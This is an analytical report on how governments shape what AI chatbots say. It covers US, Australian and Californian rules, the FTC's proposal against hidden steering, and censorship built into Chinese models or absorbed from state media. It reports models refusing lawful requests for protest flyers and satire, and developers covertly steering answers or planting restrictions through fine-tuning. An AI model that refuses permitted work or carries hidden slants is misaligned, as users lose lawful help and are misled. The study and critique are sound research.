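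Platforms would have had to assess their risks and publish their misinformation policies. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, could have demanded information, approved industry codes and written binding standards if the codes failed. Breaching a standard could have cost a company up to 5% of its global turnover. ACMA could not have ordered platforms to remove individual posts by ordinary users. Its codes and standards could have required removal only for disinformation involving fake or coordinated accounts.

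The platforms would therefore have first decided what was false, usually with the help of fact-checkers, and ACMA would have judged whether their systems were good enough. The limit on removals was a real protection, and clearer than anything in the EU's Article 35. But platforms could still have hidden or deleted lawful posts to show ACMA they were making an effort.

Australia's misinformation bill passed the lower house in November 2024, but Communications Minister Michelle Rowland withdrew it later that month, conceding that it could not pass the Senate. The conservative opposition saw it as a threat to free speech, and the Greens doubted that it would stop the deliberate mass distribution of false information. The Australian Human Rights Commission had also warned that its definitions were too broad. A voluntary industry code from 2021 remained in place.

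With the same text, a hostile government could have appointed loyal people to ACMA and written a strict standard on public confidence in the economy. Officials could then have called an accurate post about a real banking problem misleading because it left out the government's reassurances. This abuse would have depended mainly on the word "misleading", which can cover true statements.

### Falsity as a legal standard

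Governments have good reasons to act against some false statements. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date, they can lose their vote, and a correction after the polls close won't help. Laws against fraud and defamation also punish falsehoods without ending public debate. But those laws require a particular kind of harm, and often require that the speaker knew the statement was false or was careless about whether it was true. A rule based mainly on whether a statement is false gives much more power to whoever decides what is true.

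Decisions about whether a claim is false can change quickly. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, and it stopped in May as scientists and governments took the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. A careful reviewer applying Australia's definition of misinformation would probably have found such a claim impossible to verify either way, but a platform that relied on health authorities' advice in February could have classed it as false.

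Political claims also often combine facts with judgments. "The minister met the contractor on 3 May" is a checkable claim. "The minister sold the contract" may be an accusation of bribery or an angry way of describing favouritism. A classifier usually has only the sentence, without the evidence a court can hear about what the speaker meant.

An accuracy rule for chatbots also needs a reference source, like the reference data in Russia's planned check. The European Commission cites official information from electoral authorities as an example of a reliable source. That is sensible for polling hours and voter registration, but it works badly when the authority itself is in dispute, for instance when observers accuse it of changing the results. A chatbot could then report the official count, explain the observers' evidence and help a user write a complaint. If the regulator measures accuracy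 only by agreement with the official count, it may rate the chatbot as less accurate for explaining the evidence or helping with the complaint.

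## Accuracy and neutrality rules in the United States

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which sets conditions on the AI models that federal agencies buy. It appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
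- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's description of DEI combines the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex with the use of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. A model can explain these concepts without getting any fact wrong.

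Some of the order's examples are plain errors. One image model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which is inaccurate regardless of one's views on diversity. Other cases would be harder to judge. For example, a user might ask a federal housing agency's chatbot why Black families own fewer homes. An accurate answer would mention that federal agencies once denied mortgages to people of colour in neighbourhoods where white families could get them. The first principle seems to require including that history, but many people call it systemic racism, a concept the order treats as part of a harmful ideology. A cautious vendor might therefore train the model to give a vaguer answer.

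### What federal buyers must ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent agencies its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The memo repeats the order's two principles but omits the words "such as DEI" and the list of disputed concepts. An official who reads only the memo would therefore apply a more neutral standard than one who also reads the order.

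Agencies must now include terms on the principles in every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, they should also add these terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. National security systems are exempt.

A vendor has to supply at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guides for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for further details:

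- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's question
- the types of answers that filters block
- the results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of political prompts
- any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

The last item could reveal political restrictions that a developer had added for China's filing procedure.

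Unlike China's standard, the memo sets no question bank or pass mark, so vendors show compliance mostly through documents. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Weak checks make biased models harder to catch, but they also leave developers more freedom than an official list of correct answers would.

If an agency finds a breach, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can end the contract for default and charge the vendor for removing the system. The memo also tells agencies to identify the relevant terms as material to payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false statements material to a government payment can owe three times the government's loss, so a vendor that overstates its system's neutrality could face large damages.

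A vendor can contest the termination before a contract appeals board or a federal court, which might then have to decide what counts as an ideological dogma. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

A government needs some criteria for choosing its own tools. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) strongly oppose the administration's AI policy, but even these three advocacy groups accept in their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys. The order could still affect other users. If a developer complies by retraining the shared weights, instead of writing a separate system prompt for federal customers, the answers change for everyone.

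### From advertising to deception

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would apply to AI companies' dealings with the general public. Another executive order, No. 14365 of December 2025, had directed the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, according to the FTC's announcement (2026).

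The FTC reasons in four steps:

1. AI companies advertise accurate, useful answers. xAI, for instance, calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic calls its chatbot Claude "safe, accurate, and secure".
2. Consumers therefore expect a system to aim for the best answer it can give.
3. A company that secretly steers its model towards a different goal defeats that expectation.
4. If this is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions, it is deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

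The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to put "ideologically motivated distortions" in its answers to factual questions, to correct what the company sees as historical injustices. The law firm BCLP points out in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

Under the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI, ordinary errors do not count as deception. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the FTC attributes hallucinations to limits on technology and resources, not to design decisions. The same false answer could therefore be lawful or deceptive depending on what caused it. A user can't tell the cause from the answer alone, so the FTC would probably need the company's training records or internal messages.

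The second step has the weakest support. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the FTC's figure that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces the figure to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. It suggests that people trust chatbots, but it doesn't show what they expect when a question is political. EFF and its partners add that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data on this.

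### The disclosure route

According to the FTC's summary, republished in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company can avoid the charge of deception by making clear to users that its model prioritises goals other than those they asked for or would expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice has to be more prominent and persistent the further the model departs from users' expectations.

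Disclosure could work well for a product with an openly declared outlook. A Catholic publisher could offer a chatbot that follows church teaching on contraception and say so above every conversation. Disclosure is harder for a developer who believes its general chatbot gives balanced answers, because it has nothing to disclose until the FTC disagrees, and by then it may already face an investigation.

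The FTC approved the proposal 2–0. Both commissioners were Republicans, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). Public comments closed on 31 July, and a month later the official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as a proposal. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. A final statement would explain how the FTC intends to use an existing law without creating new legal duties, and a company could still dispute that interpretation in court.

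### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The FTC says Colorado's AI law could push companies into hidden steering. The original 2024 version required developers and business users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. It covered disparate impact, which occurs when a rule treats everyone alike but puts one group at a disadvantage.

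In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's law, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. According to PPC Land, a federal court then ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce it while the case continued. The legislature replaced the law in May. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the federal criticism centred on rules Colorado had already repealed. The FTC responds in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

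The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and the businesses that use the tools must notify the people affected. The law also determines how developers and these businesses share fault in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

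Suppose a bank's model rejects many applicants from one neighbourhood because it learned from decades of discriminatory lending records, and the developer adjusts it so that more of them get loans. The adjustment makes the model's predictions more accurate if the old records understated how reliable those applicants are, although the FTC might see a loss of accuracy. The supposed conflict between the two laws is hard to see, because Colorado does not require secrecy and a company could obey both by disclosing the adjustment to the bank, even if it does reduce accuracy.

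The FTC claims that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EFF and its partners reply that a policy statement cannot override state law and that Congress never gave the FTC general power over AI design. No court had ruled on the FTC's theory when the agency published the proposal.

Colorado's law has little bearing on political speech. It covers only tools intended for these kinds of decisions, so it gives developers of general chatbots no reason to change how their products describe slavery, elections or the president. The federal measures are far more likely to affect those descriptions.

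### The case against hidden steering

The FTC has identified a real problem. Users can't see a system prompt or the ratings that shaped a model, and a slight slant repeated across millions of conversations could influence people without their knowledge. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a company has designed it for materially different goals than they would expect. Sayyed supports several parts of the proposal for that reason, but says others depart significantly from the FTC's usual method of analysis.

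Supporters of disclosure would go further than the FTC. *AI Transparency*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, calls for companies to disclose their systems' values and behavioural goals, training data sources and methods of testing for bias. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the foreign policy think tank FDD, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical guidance.

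Grok is a better example than most of the FTC's own. In May 2025, it repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users who asked about baseball had no reason to expect this. A rule requiring xAI to publish its system prompts would have helped them find the cause without making the FTC decide questions of South African politics.

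### The objection that the rule targets a viewpoint

EFF and its partners argue that no neutral version of a chatbot exists for the FTC to protect. Without fine-tuning, a model is of little use for answering questions, and fine-tuning involves choices that reflect the developer's values. The groups accept that individual claims in an answer can be right or wrong, but they don't think "accuracy" can describe a model's behaviour as a whole.

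The proposal has been compared to a rule for newspapers. Papers promise to report the truth, and readers rely on that promise. But an agency that could punish a paper for secretly preferring ideology to accuracy, or make it print a warning, would have power over the paper's politics. The comparison is useful, though it doesn't settle whether the US Constitution protects a model's outputs in the same way. Newspapers also have named editors and visible opinion pages, while a chatbot presents every answer in the same voice.

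The groups have stronger evidence that the proposal itself is biased. The FTC's examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", both goals associated with the political left. A general rule against hidden steering would also cover a model trained to flatter its owner or play down climate change. The FTC also concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

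They also object to the disclosure route, because a company would have to announce that it had put an ideology ahead of accuracy, even if it believed the opposite. They prefer factual disclosures, such as system prompts and training data sources. A system prompt already exists, so a company can publish it without confessing to a bias it denies. But the prompt would reveal only part of the problem, since a developer can also build a slant into the weights through fine-tuning.

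*Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026), from the media advocacy group Free Press, distinguishes the proposal from the FTC's earlier AI cases, which concerned claims about what a product could do. In one case, DoNotPay had advertised its chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer, a claim that can be tested against the chatbot's legal work. There is no comparable test for whether an account of American history is ideological.

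Jindia and colleagues also doubt that telling a customer about slavery could be deceptive. They read the proposal very broadly, because the FTC's example involves distorting an answer, not adding context to it. But the FTC doesn't explain how to distinguish context from distortion, so a company's lawyers may read the proposal just as broadly. Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026) argues for giving independent researchers access to AI platforms instead.

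Views on the FTC's proposal do not divide neatly between conservatives and progressives. *Public Comment re*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the FTC would make subjective decisions about matters such as "politically inflammatory outputs". It compares the proposal to the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users.

### The same complaint against the Biden administration

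In December 2024, eighteen months before the FTC's proposal, Republicans accused President Joe Biden's Democratic administration of using policies on AI safety and bias for censorship. They controlled the House at the time and made the accusation in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, an interim staff report of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government.

Committee staff cited White House pressure on companies to reduce bias and "algorithmic discrimination", federal funding for tools to detect misinformation, and cooperation with foreign regulators. They feared that officials who had lost some influence over social media would try to control what AI models could write. They urged the government to stay out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and training data where those decisions concerned misinformation or bias.

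The policies they criticised were mostly non-binding. In July 2023, leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House that included research on avoiding harmful bias. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Biden's October 2023 executive order did require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results, but it did not list political ideas that models had to avoid. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

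The staff's concern was still reasonable. A company that expects regulation or wants federal contracts may treat a "voluntary" request as an instruction, and "harmful bias" is vague enough to include unpopular opinions. But there is little evidence that this changed political answers. The famous images of Black and Asian figures in historically white roles came from Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not accounted for cases where that made no sense. That explanation fits a decision by the company at least as well as it fits official pressure.

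Seven months after the staff report, Trump's order required the government to judge bias in the models it buys, and the FTC's proposal would extend this to models it doesn't buy. Both measures involve officials in the kind of decision the committee staff had told them to avoid.

### Who defines bias, and what counts as proof

The same three questions apply to both administrations' policies:

| Question | Policy under Biden | 2025 purchasing rules | 2026 FTC proposal |
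|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines bias? | NIST offered voluntary guidance; companies decided how to apply it | Each agency, under an order that names DEI as a dogma | The FTC, then a court if the company contests the case |
| What proof does a breach need? | None for the voluntary parts, which had no penalties | No fixed test; agencies assess documents and complaints | A practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers on something important to them |
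| What pressure exists without an order? | Public commitments, grants and the prospect of regulation | Fear of losing federal business | The cost and publicity of an investigation |

The power to define bias matters most when the government is wrong. EFF and its partners cite an April 2025 White House memorandum which said that a former cybersecurity official had "falsely and baselessly denied" that the 2020 election was rigged, although the official was right. They also cite the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, which now describes "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", even though a World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism.

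A chatbot that gives the accurate answer on either subject contradicts the administration. Neither the purchasing memo nor the FTC proposal directs officials to treat the government's statements as the standard for accuracy, and a court probably would not accept such a statement as proof that a true answer was false. But vendors want to avoid disputes, so they may prefer a model that describes both subjects as controversial. A later administration could put similar pressure on a model that questioned its claims.

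As written, the FTC proposal requires the most proof. The agency would have to show that a practice was likely to mislead consumers, although not that it had misled a particular person. The purchasing rules require much less, since an agency can request changes after a few complaints from its staff. A matched-prompt test would give both standards a firmer basis. A tester could ask a model to draft the best case for stricter immigration rules and the best case for looser ones, then compare how readily it helps and how good the drafts are. The test works for opinions but not for facts, because a model that gives equal support to a true and a false account of an election is not neutral in any useful sense.

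Both sides have pressured companies without issuing orders. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI and censorship. The request could expose improper pressure by that administration. It also came from a committee that can issue subpoenas, and it showed companies that they could face trouble in Congress for working on bias.

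EFF and its partners accuse the administration of treating companies according to their politics. They note that xAI won a $200 million defence contract soon after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler", while Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The Anthropic example is less clear, because Trump also accused the company in his post of trying to impose its terms of service on the military. The groups report no FTC action against xAI over Grok's steering, but FTC investigations are usually confidential until they produce a result.

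They also suggest that an earlier FTC inquiry into social media "censorship" influenced Meta's decision to loosen its rules on hateful speech. The timing doesn't support this, because Meta announced its best-known changes in January 2025, the month before the inquiry began. Meta may well have been responding to the new administration more generally, but that is harder to prove.

The measures since 2025 are easier to use against particular opinions than the policies Republicans attacked in 2024. The purchasing order names disfavoured ideas, contracts attach a financial penalty to them, and the FTC proposal threatens even companies that sell only to the public. However, neither side's complaint rests on a comparison of models' answers before and after the policy it opposes, so the complaints show how officials could influence answers but not how much they have.

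### California's election deepfake laws

Courts have reviewed California's attempt to keep false AI content out of elections. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice described her as incompetent. Elon Musk shared it on X. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that such voice manipulation should be illegal. In September he signed two laws that could apply to the parody, and Kohls sued the same day.

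AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election content with malice, meaning they knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The ban began 120 days before an election and in some cases lasted until 60 days after it. It covered fake depictions of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and fake content likely to undermine confidence in the result. Candidates, election officials and anyone who received the content could sue.

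AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a valid report and to label other such content. The threat of lawsuits over videos left online encouraged collateral censorship.

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the federal trial court in Sacramento blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. Because the law restricted speech by its content, California had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Protecting elections was a compelling interest, but the law covered far more than fraud. It applied to content that was merely likely to damage a candidate's chances, which most political satire aims to do. The state could have relied on narrower tools, such as defamation law and public corrections.

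AB 2839 allowed parody with a label, but the label's text had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video. In Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. A disclosure rule can therefore suppress a message that it formally permits. The FTC's demand for ever more prominent notices carries the same risk.

The law was also one-sided, because the politicians who wrote it restricted only fakes that made politicians look bad. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could break the law, but a fake video of the same candidate rescuing a child could not, although both might mislead voters.

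Mendez rejected AB 2655 on different grounds. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He therefore did not have to decide whether forcing platforms to remove deepfakes violated the Constitution. Section 230 might not protect an AI company in the same way, because its own model produces the content.

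The August 2025 rulings came from one trial judge and don't bind courts in other states. California could appeal to the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts across nine western states. The case did not involve a third law that Newsom signed the same day, which requires political committees to label advertisements containing AI-generated material.

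## How one country's restrictions reach users in another

Restrictions that a Chinese developer trains into a model can reach Californians who download it. A US court has no power over those restrictions, although it can strike down California's deepfake law. Several governments copied Germany's takedown law, but a model can carry restrictions abroad without any foreign government copying the law behind them. Governments can also influence foreign models through the press they control, because developers everywhere train on text from the web.

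### Restrictions in the weights

Every copy of a model includes the restrictions in its weights, as Liu and colleagues note, but not the filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters separately in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) by intercepting the traffic between five hosted Chinese chatbots and a user's browser. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each version five times. Of the 240 versions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

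When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent the model's answer, which named Xi Jinping, but the website's filter then replaced it with a content warning. These filters also affect people abroad who use the hosted services. Ablove and colleagues found the same blocking from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software to bypass internet censorship.

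Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the restrictions that remain when people run DeepSeek's R1 on their own machines in *R1dacted*. They collected about 10,000 English questions, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 would not properly answer but that three American models did not flag as harmful. In 97% of cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

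The researchers kept only questions that R1 restricted, so this set can't show how common the restrictions are. To find out, they had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 restricted every question on 66 of those subjects.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek's hosted developer interface returned an error or a blank reply for only 12 of 646 prompts on censored subjects. For another 72 prompts, R1's reasoning included keywords from the prompt but its final answer included none. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so the difference between their results doesn't isolate the effect of DeepSeek's filters. Putting the same questions to the app, the developer interface and a downloaded copy would test that effect better.

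DeepSeek also released six smaller models based on Qwen and Meta's Llama. It used a method called distillation, training them on about 800,000 examples to pass on R1's abilities. Naseh and colleagues found that these models restricted only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,000 questions, so most of R1's restrictions did not carry over. Fortune (2025) ran one of the small models on a laptop and got answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of Uyghurs. The model still wouldn't answer when asked whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

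A few examples can be enough to pass on a restriction. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then restricted its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and restricted more answers on other Chinese subjects than it had before. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. A company that trains its product on a Chinese model's answers could therefore import a restriction by accident, and ordinary performance tests would not reveal it. However, Qwen is also a Chinese model, so it may have learned the restriction more easily than others would.

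Developers probably add most of these restrictions during fine-tuning, after the first stage of training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5 from before and after fine-tuning. The researchers adjusted the earlier version until its internal activity matched the later one's on harmless prompts. The two still differed sharply on sensitive Chinese topics, while a pair of Llama 2 models treated the same way did not. Because the experiment measured only internal activity, it can't show which answers the fine-tuning changed.

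### Removing them, and finding them first

Developers can undo restrictions in open-weight models, but doing so takes work. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. R1-1776 restricted none of the 10,000 questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected. Lin notes that other groups have instead edited or removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship.

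An uncensored answer can still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues bypassed the original R1's restrictions and compared its answers with those of R1-1776, a retrained version. An AI judge found the original more accurate in 58% of cases. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. AI judges also make mistakes, but a user who switches to a retrained version has reason to check its facts.

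Testing in one language can miss a restriction. The US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Spanish regulator who tested it only in Spanish might approve it for a public library without noticing the censorship in Chinese. Good results in English may also depend on the questions. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a later Kimi model refused most of the English requests about China.

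### State media in the training data

A model can also absorb a government's views without anyone adding a restriction. In the 2026 Nature paper *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues examined this possibility in six studies, five of them on China.

The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese news articles. Newspapers had printed some of them from government scripts, and an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas had distributed the rest. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset of web text for training models, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents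 came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this material.

The researchers also tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised state media. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the text was in their training data.

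Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by further training copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. Separate copies were trained on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web text. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and compared its answers with the original model's. If the added training had no effect, the copy's answer should be the more favourable one about half the time. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects.

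After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democratic country. The original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text both described China as autocratic.

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. An AI judge picked the answer that was more favourable to China's government:

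| Model | Chinese-language answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Human raters reached a similar figure for GPT-3.5, at 75.3%. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese-language answer only about half the time. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users. But these figures measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so even 88% could consist mostly of small differences in tone.

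The last study covered 37 countries where at least 70% of a language's speakers live, such as Poland and Turkmenistan. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the national language.

This comparison shows only a correlation. People in countries with less press freedom may write more favourably about their governments for reasons other than state media, including fear. Developers may also fine-tune their models less carefully in smaller languages. The Llama experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that state-scripted text can cause a slant. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of the difference in GPT-4o or Claude comes from state-scripted text.

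Newer models may have a smaller gap between languages. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in each language. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English, the opposite of what we would expect if the bias came from Chinese-language state media. The test had only ten questions, scored mainly by Ko, so it can't settle whether the gap is shrinking.

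A government that has never regulated a chatbot can still affect what foreign chatbots say about it by filling the web with state media coverage and removing what others publish. Waight and colleagues also found signs that official vaccine schedules influence models' answers, so the same process can spread useful public information.

### The Oversight Board's test

Besides giving slanted answers, models may also refuse to help people criticise a government. The Oversight Board tested this in March 2026, in the same study in which Gemini refused to make a flyer about the King of Thailand. It used ten models from six companies to compare five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five places that don't have or don't enforce such laws (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

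For each place, the researchers named four targets: a leader, the leader's office, a governing institution and the government in general. They used seven prompts in English and repeated each one five times:

- Two asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reason to protest.
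- Two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target, or a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

The study produced 13,524 usable responses. The researchers counted evasive answers, including limericks that contained no criticism, as refusals. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 14% about the permissive ones. They refused 45% of such requests about China (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*).

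The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The DeepSeek results add to the evidence that refusals come from the models' weights. The researchers ran both models on Google's cloud with its optional safety filters turned off, so DeepSeek's own filters could not have caused the refusals. The overall gap remains without the two Chinese models, as the eight American models still average about 34% against 16%.

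The models refused about 41% of the opinion questions for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were less likely to recommend supporting a restrictive government, but also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against it. DeepSeek's models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese.

### Is it censorship by proxy?

The Oversight Board suggests that the refusals could amount to "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not anyone intended them. The phrase means that a user in a free country loses help with lawful speech because another country restricts it. For the American models, the study has no evidence of the state command or pressure that political censorship involves. Suzor, who worked on the study as a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the effects. Osmonbekov (2026) reports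 in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond.

Another plausible explanation is that models refuse in order to protect users from legal danger. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get someone arrested. When models said that people should not protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments.

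The researchers began the flyer prompt by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned. They sent it from Australia but didn't mention that in the prompt, so a model could reasonably have responded as if the user were in Bangkok or Riyadh. The Oversight Board warns that protesters in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia. That may be true, but to find out, researchers would need to repeat the requests and state the user's location.

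Legal danger doesn't explain all the results. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting President Erdoğan, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer against him. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five flyers against Lai Ching-te, the president of Taiwan, where such protests are legal. Some of its refusals included the statement that it did not make such material about any world leader, but it produced all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles.

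**Safety training on political violence** is a weaker explanation. Models refused 92% of requests involving violence for restrictive countries and 94% for permissive ones. To cause the gap, this training would have to make models treat a peaceful flyer as more dangerous in some countries than in others. That could happen if models had learned to associate protests in those countries with violence, but the study didn't test this.

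**The choice of countries** limits how far the result applies. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a very wide plausible range of 2.75 to 27. Taiwan, a democracy, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four permissive places. A dispute with China may therefore make a model cautious even where criticism is legal.

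The five restrictive countries may also share features besides their laws, such as less English-language satire about their leaders. The study did not include countries that Freedom House rates as partly free, where refusal rates should fall in between if laws are the cause. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* used a different set of politically sensitive prompts and found that the country mentioned had no effect on refusals.

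**Training data** could spread a repressive law's effects without any pressure on the developer. A model trained on hundreds of accurate news reports about Thais imprisoned for insulting the king may learn to treat such insults as forbidden. State propaganda explains the results less well, because models that had learned from a government's praise of itself should also recommend supporting it.

Developers' own choices probably matter a great deal. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, while its Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive countries. The same foreign laws applied to both models, so those laws did not force Google to build in the refusals.

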